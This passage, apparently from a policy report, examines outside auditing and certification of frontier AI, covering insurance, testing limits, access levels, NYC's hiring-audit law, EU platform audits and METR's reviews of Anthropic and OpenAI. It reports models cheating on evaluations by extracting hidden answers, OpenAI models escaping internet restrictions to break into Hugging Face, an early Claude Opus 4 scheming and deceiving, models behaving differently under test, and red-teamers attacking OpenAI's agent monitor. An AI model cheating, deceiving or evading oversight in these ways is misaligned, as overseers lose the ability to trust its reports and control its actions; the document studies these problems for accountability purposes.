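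### AI exclusions and AIUC-1

Some insurers have declined to cover AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for some of its policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to study it, but exclusions also leave businesses looking for separate cover, and a company that sells that cover has to study the risk.

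The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurer among AVERI's donors, built its business on this. Its standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as answering customers or changing records. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, data protection, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor checks the company's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or take actions it shouldn't. AIUC offers certified companies up to $50 million of insurance against such failures.

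In 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' body, announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination of how a company protects data. Desai welcomes the combination, which includes technical testing of agents and a retest every quarter. Frequent retesting suits AI much better than an annual check, because a developer can change an agent at any time. Retesting would also make it harder for an auditor to rely on copied paperwork, which the AICPA had found in some SOC 2 reports, because someone has to run the agent.

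AIUC has a strong reason to be strict only if it bears a substantial share of the losses itself. If other insurers bear most of them and AIUC earns a commission, its incentives are closer to a salesman's. Buyers should ask who pays the claims. They could also watch whether AIUC changes its tests after a claim, as fire insurers learned from fires. Ordinary business agents fail often enough, with small enough losses, for AIUC to learn from claims in this way.

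### Losses too large to insure

Insurance works only if most customers have no loss in a given year. House fires are mostly separate events, so premiums from many homeowners can pay for the few fires that happen. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and a single flaw could make all their systems fail on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by a model provider's mistake.

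Insurers also have few past cases for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and they could not cover the largest catastrophes. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have roughly $700 billion in capital. If an AI model helped someone start a comparable pandemic, insurers could pay for only a small fraction of the harm. Premiums would reflect only that fraction, so they would give developers far too little reason to prevent such a pandemic.

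Governments have shared other risks of this kind with insurers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed that the government would share the largest losses. Such a promise keeps insurance available, but it can also make insurers less careful, because taxpayers cover part of those losses.

The American system for nuclear accidents puts more of the cost on the industry. Each plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Every owner can therefore lose money because of carelessness at someone else's plant, which gives the industry another reason to take INPO's inspections seriously. Frontier developers could be made to share one another's losses in the same way. If five companies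 each owed up to $5 billion after a disaster at any of them, they would provide up to $25 billion. That is far less than a pandemic would cost, but enough for each company to want a strict certifier examining the other four.

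## Can outsiders tell whether an AI system is safe?

A certifier is of little use if it can't find an AI system's faults, even if it has secure funding, no ties to developers and plenty to lose. Engineers agreed long ago on how to measure whether a toaster's casing gets too hot, but Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves.

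### What a certificate of AI safety would have to claim

A toaster has one job, and its standard lists the main ways it can go wrong. A general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and, if the developer connects it to other programs, sends emails or deletes files. Testers can try only a small sample of these uses, and a badly chosen sample can make the testing pointless. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

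Unlike a toaster, an AI product keeps changing after its release. Even without changing the model, a developer can raise the risk by giving it a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "configuration drift". To guard against it, a certificate would have to name the version, safeguards and tools it covers, and lapse when any of them changed substantially. Nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a substantial change.

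Many of the safeguards are outside the model. Developers run programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers, and their staff look for signs of abuse. Good safeguards may keep a model with dangerous abilities from doing much harm, but even a model that refuses harmful requests may do harm as part of a larger system. A user can also split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts, which no test of single answers would catch. Anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without these safeguards.

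Some harms appear only after release. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover emotional dependence on chatbots and psychosis that AI triggers or worsens. These develop over many conversations with particular people, so testers can't reproduce them in a few weeks in a laboratory. An auditor would have to study complaints and incident reports, much as UL collected reports of accidents.

A model can also harm people outside the company without ever going on sale, which a toaster maker's prototypes rarely do. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers increasingly use their most capable models in their own research, which most outside testing doesn't cover. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face got around their internet restrictions during internal testing. Hugging Face would have learned nothing about that danger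 from a certificate for OpenAI's public products.

### Why finding nothing proves so little

A single success can show that a model has a dangerous ability, for example when a tester gets it to write a program that breaks into a server and the program works. A failure is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, its safeguards may have blocked the answer, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way.

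A test that finds no dangerous answers only puts an upper limit on how often a model gives them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a fraction p of requests, and a tester sends n requests chosen at random. The chance of seeing no dangerous answers is (1−p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n safe answers, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 safe answers, that limit is one in 1,000, so a product that handled 100 million similar requests a day could still give up to 100,000 dangerous answers daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million safe answers.

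Even this holds only if users ask the same kinds of things as the tester. Attackers choose their requests deliberately, and they can keep trying. A trick that works on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 tries. So the worst a system can do is at least as bad as the worst behaviour a tester finds, and may be worse.

AI testers can examine only a sample of what a model might do, just as a laboratory might test only five toasters out of a million. But engineers understand why insulation fails, so they can reason from five toasters to the rest. Nobody has a comparable theory of why AI models fail, so AI testers have to rely much more on the sample. If experts who have months to work and can retrain the model fail to find a dangerous ability, that is better evidence of its absence than if two people fail to find it in a week. A certifier that reports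 finding no dangerous ability should therefore also report how thoroughly it searched.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

People in the field use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator with grey-box access sees some of the model's internal workings. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a business that uses another company's model, and so has the logs and instructions but can't see inside the model. Readers of a certificate would learn more from a list of what the auditor could see than from one of these labels.

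Most outside evaluators can only send a model requests and read its answers. This is enough to show that the model has an ability, to find ways past its safeguards, and to measure how often a given version fails on a fixed set of requests. It is a poor way to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. If the developer also reveals the model's written reasoning, the tester can often tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. Even for basic access, Brundage and colleagues describe developers' systems that allow too few requests, fail after hours of testing, or switch to a weaker model without warning when busy.

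Developers can also provide a "helpful-only" version, which they haven't trained to refuse harmful requests, and turn off the classifiers. If this version fails at a task too, refusal can't be the explanation. If, for example, it completes 60 of 100 harmful tasks and the version on sale completes three, the auditor knows that the model has the ability and that the public depends almost entirely on the safeguards for protection. The safeguards then need rigorous testing of their own.

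Auditors can measure more precisely if they can see the model's internal workings. Before a model produces each word or part of a word, it assigns a probability to every candidate. An auditor who can read these probabilities can calculate the chance of one particular dangerous answer, even if it is one in a million. An auditor who can only ask questions would need about 3 million tries to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer.

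Some evaluators are also allowed to train the model further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Evaluators with full access can examine and alter the model's internal activity, which has also exposed hidden abilities and misbehaviour. But researchers can't yet understand that activity well enough to declare a model harmless.

Developers have reasons to be careful with such access. An evaluator could use the probabilities to work out a model's size, and with deeper access might reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk, for example by letting evaluators run their analyses on the developers' servers, so that the weights never leave.

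Training records can show things that no test of the finished model can, such as how much material on dangerous biology went into the model and whether the training data included the test questions. Records of computing power can reveal models that the company hasn't mentioned, which could be riskier than the best-known model the auditor is examining. If a company's chips could have done 100 units of work last year and its records account for only 70, the auditor should ask about the other 30.

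Finally, staff and internal documents show whether a company does what it claims. An auditor can ask who can stop a release, and whether anyone has overruled the people who ran the tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor who receives a million documents is no better off than one who receives none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

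Embedded assessors would have that access. In the embedded-assessment paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and that developers give a reason when they refuse a request. But Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An assessment organization could reduce this danger by regularly replacing its embedded staff, although each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

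Access also has to last long enough. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of a model, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually have to rely on tests they already own, because they have no time to design new ones or rerun those that fail. But over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version released may differ from the one evaluated.

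### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can give. At higher levels, the auditor needs more time and access and takes less on trust. The table summarises the levels and gives the date by which Brundage and colleagues thought, in January 2026, that each might be feasible.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Practicable |
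|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with classifiers on or off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some internal workings; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
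| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, staff and decisions; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and unannounced visits by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

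At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. That check would make it harder for a developer to do what Federal Pacific did when it sent the laboratory a better product than the one it sold. The developer may pay for the audit at these two levels, but AAL-3 requires someone else to pay.

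AAL-4 is meant to catch a developer determined to cheat. The idea comes from arms control, where countries that distrust each other need proof that the other side is keeping its promises. Inspectors might destroy a sample of chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety.

They place the best current practice at AAL-1 and count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

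The embedded assessments that followed in 2026 don't fit neatly into any level. The assessors worked with internal material that an AAL-1 auditor would seldom see, but they spent only three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI, and they examined a small part of each company. A single level can't describe an audit that is deep in one area and shallow or absent in others, so auditors could grade access, length and scope separately.

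The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, so an AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer is careless. They are also easy to misread, because "audited at AAL-3" would look like a mark of quality in an advertisement, just as "ISO certified" does. Anyone who sees the phrase would still need to know what the auditor found.

Another objection is that the two lower levels assume a fairly honest company. The implant maker PIP hid its unapproved gel whenever it expected an audit, and a developer could similarly hide a risky model during an AAL-1 audit. The lower levels still have some value, because carelessness may well be more common than fraud, and an auditor at AAL-2 has a reasonable chance of noticing that a company skipped a test or reported only its best results.

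The scheme also lacks evidence that audits at higher levels find more faults. Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches and want an oversight body to define them more exactly. Researchers could plant ten known faults in a model and a set of company records, then give both to separate teams working at AAL-1 and AAL-2. If the AAL-1 teams found four faults on average and the AAL-2 teams found eight, buyers would have some idea of what they get for the extra cost of an AAL-2 audit.

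The paper's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work or influence if audits became routine. Not every co-author endorses every claim. The scheme leaves out most questions about models whose weights anyone can download. An auditor can study such a model freely, but the developer can't recall it if the audit finds problems.

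### Tests that wear out and results that disagree

Even auditors with excellent access need good tests, and AI tests quickly stop being useful. Sometimes the questions leak into the training data, so a high score may show only that the model was trained on the answers. Models also improve, and once a model correctly answers nearly every question on a test for a dangerous ability, the test can no longer rule that ability out.

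In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this point on most of the automated tests it used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy in AI research. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They probably knew the model better than anyone, but an outsider can't repeat a survey of their opinions the way a laboratory can repeat a measurement.

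The same month, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 14.5 hours. METR had too few tasks hard enough for the model, so its 95% confidence interval ran from six hours to 98. A certifier could hardly enforce a limit of, say, 40 hours with a measurement this imprecise.

New questions help only as long as developers don't train on them. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep or train on an auditor's questions without permission. They also suggest that auditors hide distinctive text among the questions to check later whether a model has learned it. But if a test is secret, other experts can't judge whether it is any good.

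Two honest testers can also get very different results from the same model. Differences in computing power and setup may partly explain why Epoch measured a much lower FrontierMath score for o3 than OpenAI did. The number of attempts allowed can matter just as much. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on a single try, it will score about 20% with one try per problem and about 83% with eight tries if it needs only one success. A customer may care more about the first figure, but the second is a better measure of danger because an attacker can keep trying.

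Evaluators also disagree about how much ability is too much, and often don't write down their threshold. Two certifiers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same answers. A useful standard would have to set the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and the pass mark before testing began.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test or infer who is asking, so good behaviour during testing is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a household appliance.

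### Too few assessors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations dedicated to outside safety evaluation of frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time employees in total at the start of 2026. They put METR's staff at between 21 and 50 and Apollo Research's at between 15 and 20. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, was much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

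Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. If five developers each needed a team of 40, the audits would occupy 200 people. That could be more than half the field and would leave few others to develop new tests or check the auditors' work. Some of the remaining experts would also be unsuitable as lead auditors because they own shares in AI companies.

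AI companies can easily pay staff more than the organisations that examine them can. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, whereas the AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year. Some specialists accept the lower pay because they care about the work or worry about AI. But a field that relies mostly on these motives to recruit will tend to attract people with similar views, which is one of critics' complaints about METR.

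Brundage and colleagues suggest enlarging the pool of assessors by training university researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. Large accounting or security firms could also hire specialists for the parts of an audit they can't do themselves. Both would take time, and a law that required many more audits before there were enough assessors would encourage quick, shallow ones.

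### What testing costs, and whether AI can do more of it

Money is a smaller obstacle for the leading developers than for the organisations that test them. Brundage and colleagues guess, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 might cost several million dollars a year. A company that spends billions on computing could easily afford any of these, but a start-up might not.

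Computing could take up much of an auditor's budget. If one attempt at a long task costs $50 in computing, giving three versions of a model ten attempts at each of 200 tasks would cost $300,000, the low-end estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. Developers can provide the computing free, but then they decide how much testing gets done.

AI agents could help a small team do much more, since they can invent test cases, search millions of lines of records and repeat a test every time the developer changes the product. But they can also make mistakes that nobody notices. The outside team that studied the Hugging Face incident had far more material than its members could read, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe in the embedded-assessment paper as often unreliable. If the agents run on the model under audit, or a closely related one, they may also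 share its blind spots.

An auditor can measure how unreliable the AI agents are by planting known problems in the records and counting how many the agents find. If they find 90 of 100, the auditor has a rough idea of how much they miss elsewhere, although real problems may be harder to spot than planted ones. Experts would still have to decide what to look for and judge whether a finding matters, so AI tools are likely to reduce the shortage of assessors but not end it.

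### What an outsider can certify now

Security controls are the easiest part of an AI company to certify, because security auditors have checked them in other companies for many years. Auditors can confirm who is able to copy a model's weights and whether the company logs each access. They can also hire penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission. A certifier can then state that certain controls were in place and that a skilled team failed to break in during a set period, but it can't promise that a foreign intelligence service would fail too. Methods for checking defences specific to AI, such as protection against tampering with the training data, are less mature.

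An outsider can also certify that a developer followed its own published safety framework. If the framework requires ten tests before release and a delay when any result passes a limit, an auditor with access to records and staff can check whether the company ran all ten and delayed release when required. The auditor can also repeat a few of the tests. But the certificate is only as good as the framework. Brundage and colleagues find that companies' frameworks often set a very high bar for what counts as unacceptable risk and make vague claims about how well their safeguards work. A certificate based on such a framework would have the same weakness as one for ISO/IEC 42001.

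Certifiers can vouch for claims about specific abilities if the claims are narrow enough. A certifier might report that a named version of an AI system, with its usual safeguards, helped with 12 of 500 harmful requests, or that three experts spent four weeks trying to make it design a new cyberattack and failed. The certificate should carry a date and lapse when the developer makes a substantial change to the system.

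No outsider can yet certify that a frontier model is safe in general, that it completely lacks a dangerous ability, or that its safeguards will withstand every attacker. No one can vouch for how it will behave in situations unlike those in the tests. Without reliable records of how a company used its computing power, a certifier also can't rule out that the company has a secret model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses without good reason to hand over evidence.

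## What have outside audits of AI found and changed so far?

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, one of the first laws to require outside audits of AI. The law covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Audits of large online platforms followed in the European Union, and in 2026 outside evaluators began working inside the companies that train frontier models.

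### Hiring software in New York

An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor to check it for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. It must also notify candidates at least 10 business days before using it. Langley (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*, puts the penalty for a first violation at $500.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. If the software passes 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, the pass rates are 30% and 18%, so the impact ratio for women is 18/30, or 0.6. The employer has to publish that figure, but the law sets no minimum, so the employer can keep using the software. A rejected woman could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, and the published ratio might help her.

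The required calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability among the problems that need attention. They work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits.

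Few employers published audit reports. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke it. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the software's output is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other, or can overrule a human decision. An employer whose recruiters also read the applications can easily conclude that it is exempt. In Lizzeri's model of certification, almost every seller applies for a certificate because buyers assume the worst of those without one. New York's employers face little such pressure, since an applicant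 can't tell whether an employer that publishes no audit uses no software, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law.

The city agency that enforces the law had trouble telling them apart too. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief public auditor, published a review of the agency's work. The agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations in the same group. The comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, explains that the agency struggled most when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints.

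The failure came to light because someone else examined the same cases, as happened with the hospitals that state inspectors visited after the Joint Commission. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has since promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. The comptroller's audit of the agency may therefore have changed more in New York than any other audit.

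### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Among other things, the companies that run them must assess the risks of their recommender systems, the AI that decides which posts or videos each user sees. Every year they must hire an independent auditor to check whether they comply with the act, and publish the auditor's report.

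Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first reports in late 2024. The accounting giants KPMG, Deloitte and EY did nearly all the audits, and many of them already did business with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*. Two smaller firms, FTI Consulting and Holistic AI, audited X and Wikipedia.

Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 platforms got a negative opinion in the first round. Wikipedia was the exception. In the second round, a year later, 19 of the 21 platforms that published reports got negative opinions. The other two were Stripchat, a pornography site, which got a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat, which got a positive one with comments, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

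These totals make the audits look harsher than they were, because a platform gets a negative overall opinion if it fails a single obligation. KPMG (2026) apparently counted the opinions on each obligation separately, and found that only 11% were negative in the first round and 6% in the second. Suppose a platform has 30 obligations and the same independent chance of failing each one. At 11%, it has a 97% chance of failing at least one, and at 6%, it still has an 84% chance. The overall opinion is therefore likely to stay negative even when the number of failures nearly halves. A platform with one small fault also gets the same overall opinion as a platform with ten serious ones.

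The fall from 11% to 6% might mean that platforms fixed their faults, or that auditors became easier to satisfy. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in the first explanation.

Auditors also avoided some of the most important questions. KPMG notes that investigations by the European Commission, which enforces the act, limited the overall conclusions. The large accounting firms tried to establish a norm for auditing matters under investigation through an industry group, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). FTI did not follow this norm and gave X negative opinions on matters the Commission was still investigating, including how X managed risks to society. X then hired a different auditor. AliExpress was the only other platform among the original 19 to switch.

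X's new auditor still gave it a negative opinion. But other audit firms could see that the only firm to test the norm had lost its client.

DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for leaving gaps in their coverage and for being reluctant to interpret the law or seriously assess risks to society, especially those from recommender systems. It also finds that platforms defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. An auditor who accepts such a benchmark is checking whether the company met its own target, and ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness. Disclosing the benchmarks was still useful because it allowed outsiders to argue about them.

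A negative opinion has some legal effect. Platforms must respond to the auditor's recommendations in a second report, as IEU Monitoring explains, and justify any they don't carry out. The Commission, not the auditor, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading blue checkmarks, poor records of advertisements and researchers' lack of access to data. The Commission had opened that investigation in 2023, before X's first audit report, so the audits didn't prompt it.

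### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No law required METR's 2026 reviews at Anthropic. At first METR mostly examined reports that Anthropic had written about its own models. In March METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and judged that it generally presented its evidence clearly. In May METR (2026) was much more critical of another report's section on AI that automates AI research. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions.

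METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team had six evaluators and that Anthropic could not veto their findings.

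METR had by then spent two months on a deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, so they depended on the company's records and staff.

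Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear goal. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

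Access to internal data mattered here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone would be consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Scores from models that Anthropic had not released make that explanation much harder to defend. METR also knew when Anthropic staff had started using each of these models, which outsiders could not have learned from product launches.

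### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The exact size of the speed-up mattered because a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depended on it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

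In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this to investors. The private version gave a less certain estimate. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

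METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic's sentence was accurate might have passed it, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR had read both versions, so it could see that the sentence left out the company's own doubts.

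METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down. But METR's agreement allowed it to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

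Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and people who worry about a race between AI companies might welcome the secrecy. But the details would also be worth money to a competitor, so Anthropic had both a safety reason and a commercial reason to redact them, and an outsider can't tell which one led to a particular redaction.

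In the week METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic had the same data and was already moving towards it. Without METR, Anthropic would probably still have said something about the threshold, but it would have been less likely to publish the doubts in its private August report.

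### What OpenAI allowed

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a document that describes the model and its safety tests. The card often summarizes outside evaluations, and the evaluators sometimes publish longer accounts.

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's raw written reasoning. It also answered questions about its safety practices and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR does not state how long it had for the tests. Its staff worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of the evaluation.

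METR tried to estimate the length of software task that the model could complete half the time, as it had for Claude Opus 4.6. The model kept cheating, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those attempts were left out, with a confidence interval for the last figure of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

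It nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the conclusion relied partly on trusting OpenAI. The public did learn about the cheating, which would matter to any business planning to leave the model working unsupervised.

METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

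### Faults that companies fixed

Outside audits have more clearly led to fixes than to delays. METR's *Updates* reports that one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. The same two people could return to check the patches with little effort.

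Government testers have had similar results. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found a way for an attacker to take over a ChatGPT agent's session, and that the company had fixed the flaw within one business day. Such findings are easy to act on because the tester can demonstrate the fault, the repair is usually cheap, and the company wants its product to be secure.

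Claude Opus 4 is one of the clearer cases of outside testers warning about a model before its release. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card, Apollo Research tested an early version and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version, in which it believed the problem was largely fixed. Apollo's advice was not binding, and Anthropic's own staff had noticed similar behaviour, so the company might have fixed the problem anyway. The warning still made it harder for Anthropic to release the early version unchanged, because the company would have had to ignore or hide the advice.

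A finding that a company has assessed its overall risk poorly is harder to act on than the discovery of a security hole. Fixing the problem might mean months of delay, and the company can reasonably argue that the evidence is ambiguous. When METR found the case in Anthropic's risk report inadequate in May, no rule required the company to stop any activity until it had a better case.

### Which companies volunteer

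METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its reports on particular models since 2023. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission. If a company keeps its weights private and refuses to cooperate, outside auditors can run only the tests that any customer could run.

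More companies have volunteered. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents might escape control inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no redactions mattered to its conclusions, except for a few that it marks. But four willing companies are poor evidence about the unwilling ones, which may have more to hide or may simply dislike the cost.

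New York's figures could be misleading for the same reason. The law requires audits, but employers decide whether it applies to them, so it can produce the same bias as a voluntary scheme. Suppose half of all employers use software with an impact ratio of 0.6 for women and half use software with a ratio of 0.9. If 3% of the first group and 9% of the second publish their audits, the average published ratio is 0.825, although the true average is 0.75.

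A company that volunteers for an audit can still choose which questions it will answer. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. METR disclosed this, and also that one of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic made during that period. It acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

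Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence METR read. Congress could also demand similar evidence from companies that have never given METR access.

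## What do laws and public pledges require of outside AI auditors?

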